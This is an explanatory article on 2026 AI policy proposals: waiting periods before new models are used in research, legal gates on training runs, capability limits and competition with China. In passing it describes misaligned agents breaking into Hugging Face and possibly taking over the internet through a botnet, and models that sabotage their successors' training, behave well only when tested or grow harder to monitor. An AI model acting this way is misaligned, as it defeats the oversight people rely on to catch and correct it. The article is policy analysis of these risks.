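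In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. Mowshowitz thinks this could be an acceptable bargain if the government enforced the federal law properly. But he warns that Congress might weaken the state rules while copying them, that officials might enforce them selectively, and that fines of a few million dollars would mean little to companies of this size. States would then no longer have the power to fix these problems.

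The main dispute over the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a draft that appeared around the same time, was also about overriding state laws. If a federal law replaced SB 53 with only a test before release, internal use could be less regulated than it is now, even if the release rules were stronger.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

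The word "imminent" would make the blocking power hard to use before training. The government would have to convince a judge that a model nobody had built was about to cause a catastrophe. It could make a better case against a finished model, but by then the best time to prevent theft might have passed. The draft would suit a case where someone was about to release a model with a demonstrated, uncontrolled ability to attack infrastructure.

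| Proposal | When government would get involved | Power to stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | When CAISI evaluates one of the most capable models | None for CAISI, which would only recommend safeguards |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | When it can show imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, through a court |

### Could a legal gate before training work?

The best argument for legally requiring safeguards before a developer can proceed is that the law would apply to competitors too, which would answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone. If every large American developer had to have the same security before training, none would fall behind another by obeying. A law would also be harder to drop than a company policy, and it could protect members of the public who have no say in a company's decisions.

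Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The EU can regulate a foreign company that wants to sell there, but not one that trains a model abroad and keeps it for its own use. A strict American requirement to have safeguards in place first might therefore delay American companies while a foreign competitor continued. Whether that makes the world less safe depends partly on how easily the competitor could steal the American models, since weak security at American companies could help it catch up just as a long delay could.

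Lawmakers would also need a rule for deciding which training runs to stop. Computing power is a convenient test because companies know in advance how much they plan to use, but it is a poor measure of danger. If others could match the fiftyfold saving that Magic reports, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need only 2 × 10^24, which is below both the Californian and the EU thresholds. California has asked officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, and the Commission can change its threshold or add individual models. Both approaches require officials to notice in time that dangerous models can be trained below the threshold.

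Checking that companies obey would be difficult but possible. A hypothetical company with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how much electricity they use could therefore rule out a very large secret run in a small data centre.

In a large data center, the inspector would also need to know whether the chips were training a new model, continuing to train an old one or answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes this harder to tell from the outside, because the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. A company could also describe the start of a major run as an experiment, or divide the work into several smaller runs and combine the results. Inspectors would need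 access to internal records, which would be valuable enough to be a target for theft.

Security is easier to check in advance than a model's future abilities. Before there are any weights to steal, an auditor can inspect the building, try to break into the network and check who has access. A law could require a certain level of security for every training run above a threshold without anyone having to predict whether the model would be dangerous. Such a law would sometimes delay a harmless model. It would also need repeated checks, because a company can pass an inspection and later connect the training cluster to the internet.

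A gate that also required filters and controls on the model's behaviour would be much harder to write. Nobody can test those safeguards on a model that doesn't exist, so officials would have to approve a plan, then check again during training. This would give them considerable power over which companies could compete. Mowshowitz's worry about selective enforcement applies more strongly here than to a fine, because an official who disliked a company could stop its next model by asking for more evidence. Published standards, deadlines for decisions and a right to appeal would reduce that danger, but the regulator would still need staff who understood the technology well enough to refuse for good reasons.

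## Should the next training run wait until safeguards are ready?

No US or EU law in force requires a developer to wait for safeguards before training its next model. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait two or three months before using each new frontier model in research on its successors, and that officials be able to block training runs. The same autumn, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on capability levels that nobody will pass without adequate safeguards.

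### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei didn't sign it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In his September essay, Amodei says slowing down made little sense then because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could learn little from them about more dangerous models. He thinks researchers can learn more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

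He was persuaded by AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and by the break-in at Hugging Face. He accepts that the break-in did little economic damage, but worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

That forecast assumes that alignment won't improve much as models become more capable. Astra behaved better than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, which gives some reason to hope that alignment will improve, though OpenAI warned against relying on such results.

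Amodei proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, as some banks do with regulators. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists four levels of ambition for a deal with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

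He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it. He didn't ask anyone to postpone a particular training run.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay. Altman also accepted that existing frameworks dealt with safeguards too late. He said they had focused on deploying finished models and that the industry now had to make development itself safe, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

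President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, but on 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on self-regulation. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump described the accord as "morally binding".

### What Anthropic postponed

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei gave alignment as well as security as a reason for moving pretraining of Anthropic's next model to January. The company has also started to hold models back at other points:

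- Before a more powerful training run, the company carries out a risk assessment, which its Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).
- Before it adopts a major new training method, it checks whether the method would make models less safe or harder to monitor, as Mathur reports.
- It limited internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.
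- It is postponing the general release of some advanced models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

These steps come close to the rule that Anthropic dropped in February, which required training to wait for security. But Anthropic now decides case by case, so it could choose not to wait next time.

Some critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. This is less likely because Anthropic told investors about the delay on 26 October, before the planned November start, and giving them a false reason would have carried a legal risk.

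Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the six weeks will make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of a two- or three-day delay, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates it. The estimated delay is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

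Both figures can be right, since a company can release its next model six weeks late without losing six weeks of research. The delay also gives Anthropic more time to improve its protections before the new model's weights exist, a security benefit that neither figure measures. The size of that benefit depends on how much the protections improve by January.

### How a waiting period slows the feedback loop

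Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control.

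In a hypothetical example, a company produces a new model every 60 days, and each model does all the research for the next. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 23%, to 74 days. A 60-day wait doubles the cycle, and a 90-day wait makes it two and a half times as long.

These are upper limits, because the company can keep using older models during the wait. If the previous model is 80% as productive as the new one, it does about 11 days' worth of the new model's work in 14 days, so the company loses about three days of work. The table shows how quickly this loss shrinks as the older model's productivity approaches the new one's.

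| Productivity of the older model, compared with the new one | Cycle with a 14-day wait | Cycle with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74 days (23% longer) | 120 days (100% longer) |
| 50% | 67 days (12% longer) | 90 days (50% longer) |
| 80% | 63 days (5% longer) | 72 days (20% longer) |

A wait slows research most when a new model is much better than the last, which is also when people have most to learn about it. It also has more effect when the time between models is shorter. If models came every 20 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen that time by as much as 70%. If each model had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would limit developers to about 26 generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six, however fast the research became.

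Lifland estimates how much waiting periods would delay two milestones, if companies applied them to every small improvement in their models:

| Wait | AI fully automates AI research | AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians of very wide ranges. In both rows, the first milestone comes about one waiting period later and the second about two, so in this forecast the delay doesn't keep growing over many generations.

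### What can people learn during the wait?

If older models are nearly as good, waiting to use a new model in research hardly slows the work, and it gives staff time to study the new model before it can influence its successor. The main benefit is protection against sabotage. A model that would plant weaknesses in the next training run cannot do so until staff have examined it, and they know the older model used in the meantime better.

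A waiting period works only if testers can find the problem before it ends. Two weeks is enough for many tests, and OpenAI needed only several days to conclude that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. But METR's investigation of how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. Even 90 days may not be enough for a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them.

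Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research, and that Amodei's essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or keep a public log. Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher. Checking who uses the model is easier. OpenAI's Control Room already withholds output from research jobs that lack an approved safety case, and Anthropic could use similar software to reserve a new model for approved safety projects. Anthropic's outside evaluators could then inspect the records.

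Another difficulty is deciding which models have to wait. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Amodei's proposed law would apply the wait to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

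### What Amodei wants the law to require

Amodei also wants Congress to apply much the same measures to every company at or near the frontier. His five principles, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out, would take effect at different stages:

| Principle | When it applies | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies assess risks and disclose serious incidents | Before training, internal use and release | Not by itself |
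| The government or licensed outsiders test and audit models | During training and internal use, and before release | Yes, if officials find the risk unacceptable |
| Evaluators get access like that of employees | Continuously | No |
| New models wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Before a model is used to improve its successors | No, but it can delay the next one |
| Safety and security must match a model's capabilities | When a model reaches a set level | Yes |

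This would go much further than the laws in force, because officials could stop a model that no customer had ever used.

The fifth principle comes closest to requiring training to wait for safeguards. Amodei wants officials to be able to block the training or deployment of models that "reach certain capability thresholds" without matching safeguards. But a model reaches a threshold during training, so officials could more easily interrupt that run or block the next one than prevent that run from starting. To prevent it from starting, they would need a forecast of the model's abilities or a security standard that applied to every large run.

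Amodei's proposal is also much stricter than the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Tech Trenches considers the draft a better guide to what Anthropic wants, because the company didn't write it for the public. Anthropic may instead have changed its position after safety advocates criticised the draft. The company could settle the question by publishing a bill that matches the essay, but the speed limit has no legal text or sponsor in Congress yet.

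### OpenAI's limits on capability

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies adopt two principles. The first is a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They think even a perfectly aligned AI would need the limit, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand.

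The second principle requires developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, despite that measure's weaknesses. To pass the first, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested, as one possible milestone, a more advanced replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

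Monitoring is a sensible first condition for the next training run because OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If companies continue without a better way to monitor models, they may lose one of their main ways of noticing that something has gone wrong. But a model that is easy to monitor can still be easy to steal, so monitoring can't be the only condition.

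The proposal sets no number for the first threshold, no date, and nobody to check whether a company has met the conditions. Altman himself described it as a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The most important missing detail is who decides whether safeguards are good enough. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it described the necessary safeguards in the same announcement and judged their adequacy itself. A shared standard will change little if each company still judges its own safeguards.

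OpenAI complains that it has to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". A common limit would help, but only if OpenAI's rivals join. Google, one of those rivals, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei thinks some agreements between competitors would need the government's help to be legal, while Altman said in September that companies could start without new laws or an exemption from competition law. Altman is probably right about sharing test methods and safety cases, but a promise among rivals not to train better models carries a much greater legal risk.

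### Would risk assessments change anything?

Mowshowitz supports Amodei's first three principles but doubts they would have much force. He can't see how to define a risk assessment that would be hard for a company such as xAI or Meta to game if it wanted to, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. Anthropic already has one framework to comply with California law and another for its own decisions. The major companies test their models before release anyway, so a law that only required tests would add little.

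Still, a good assessment can be useful even if nobody has to act on it. Mowshowitz says the existing reports have often revealed things that were embarrassing for the companies or very alarming. A company is also less likely to overlook a danger if it has to write about it before training starts. But the assessment doesn't make training wait for safeguards if the company can describe the danger and then begin the run anyway.

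Outside evaluators could make it harder to write a misleading assessment. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for promising to give them access, but says the companies haven't given them as much as employees have, partly to protect valuable secrets. The conflict between secrecy and access will be most serious for research on new training methods, because that is the work evaluators most need to see and also what companies most want to keep secret.

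The power to block a run would let the government act on the assessments. Lifland supports it, although he expects many disputed decisions. He says nobody can measure the risks well enough to avoid disputes, but the government is still better placed than the companies to weigh their profits against the public's safety. Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A law could also put the burden of proof on the company, so that a run would wait when the evidence was unclear. Amodei doesn't appear to go that far, since he would let officials block a model only if it "presents an unacceptable risk".

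### Would the rules protect the companies that want them?

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, attacked Amodei's plan the day it came out. He argues that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could shut it down.

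The first worry applies to new companies trying to reach the frontier, but not to most small companies, because the rules would cover only those at or near it. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, can afford testing, evaluators and a long wait, but these would take a much larger part of a newcomer's money. Governments could reduce this burden by paying for the tests, though secure buildings would still be expensive.

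A waiting period is poorly suited to protecting a leader, however, because it delays whoever has just trained the best model, and two or three months is a large part of any American company's lead. If every company obeys, the gaps between them may stay about the same. A leader sure of staying ahead would gain little from such a rule, but one that was losing its lead might welcome it, as some of Anthropic's critics suspect.

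The worry about officials is harder to answer. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and people to keep the right to sue, so that a weak federal regulator wouldn't be the only protection. Neither measure would help a company if an official blocked its training run for political reasons.

### Would China take the lead?

Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and an American law wouldn't bind companies in China. Suppose an American company is 180 days ahead of a Chinese rival, and each produces a new model every 60 days. If the American company has to wait 60 days each time and its older models are useless for research, the rival catches up in about a year. If the older models are 80% as productive as the new ones, it takes about three years. A waiting period that greatly slows the feedback loop will therefore also greatly reduce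 the lead.

Amodei proposes slowing China down through export controls on chips and better protection against theft and distillation. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially because a Chinese company that caught up would then have to advance the frontier by itself. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers have been copying American models, since slower American progress would also leave them less to copy.

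The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that casts doubt on relying on chip export controls. In one scenario, the leader pauses while the other player sprints to catch up. This stops when the second player comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when it gets fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China would be more useful than tightening export controls. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

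So far, neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins" and reports that Chinese state media saw the September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI. An agreement to slow down would also be hard to verify, since training can look like ordinary use from outside a data centre.

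### Are a few months enough?

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety research needs. He thinks it will take many years to learn, with high confidence, how to align AI that is far more capable than people. The United States can't slow down alone for that long without losing its lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China was determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

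Amodei still thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build it safely, or why he would notice if that stopped being true. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included China.

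Amodei's figures partly support Lifland. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment, but says the American lead is usually a year at most. Without cooperation from China, even a one-year delay would use up the whole lead, unless export controls and better security lengthened it. Lifland therefore welcomes a 60-to-90-day wait but wants a longer one. He also sees some value in Anthropic's 14-day trial as practice, since a company that has never kept its best model out of its own research may struggle to do so for months.
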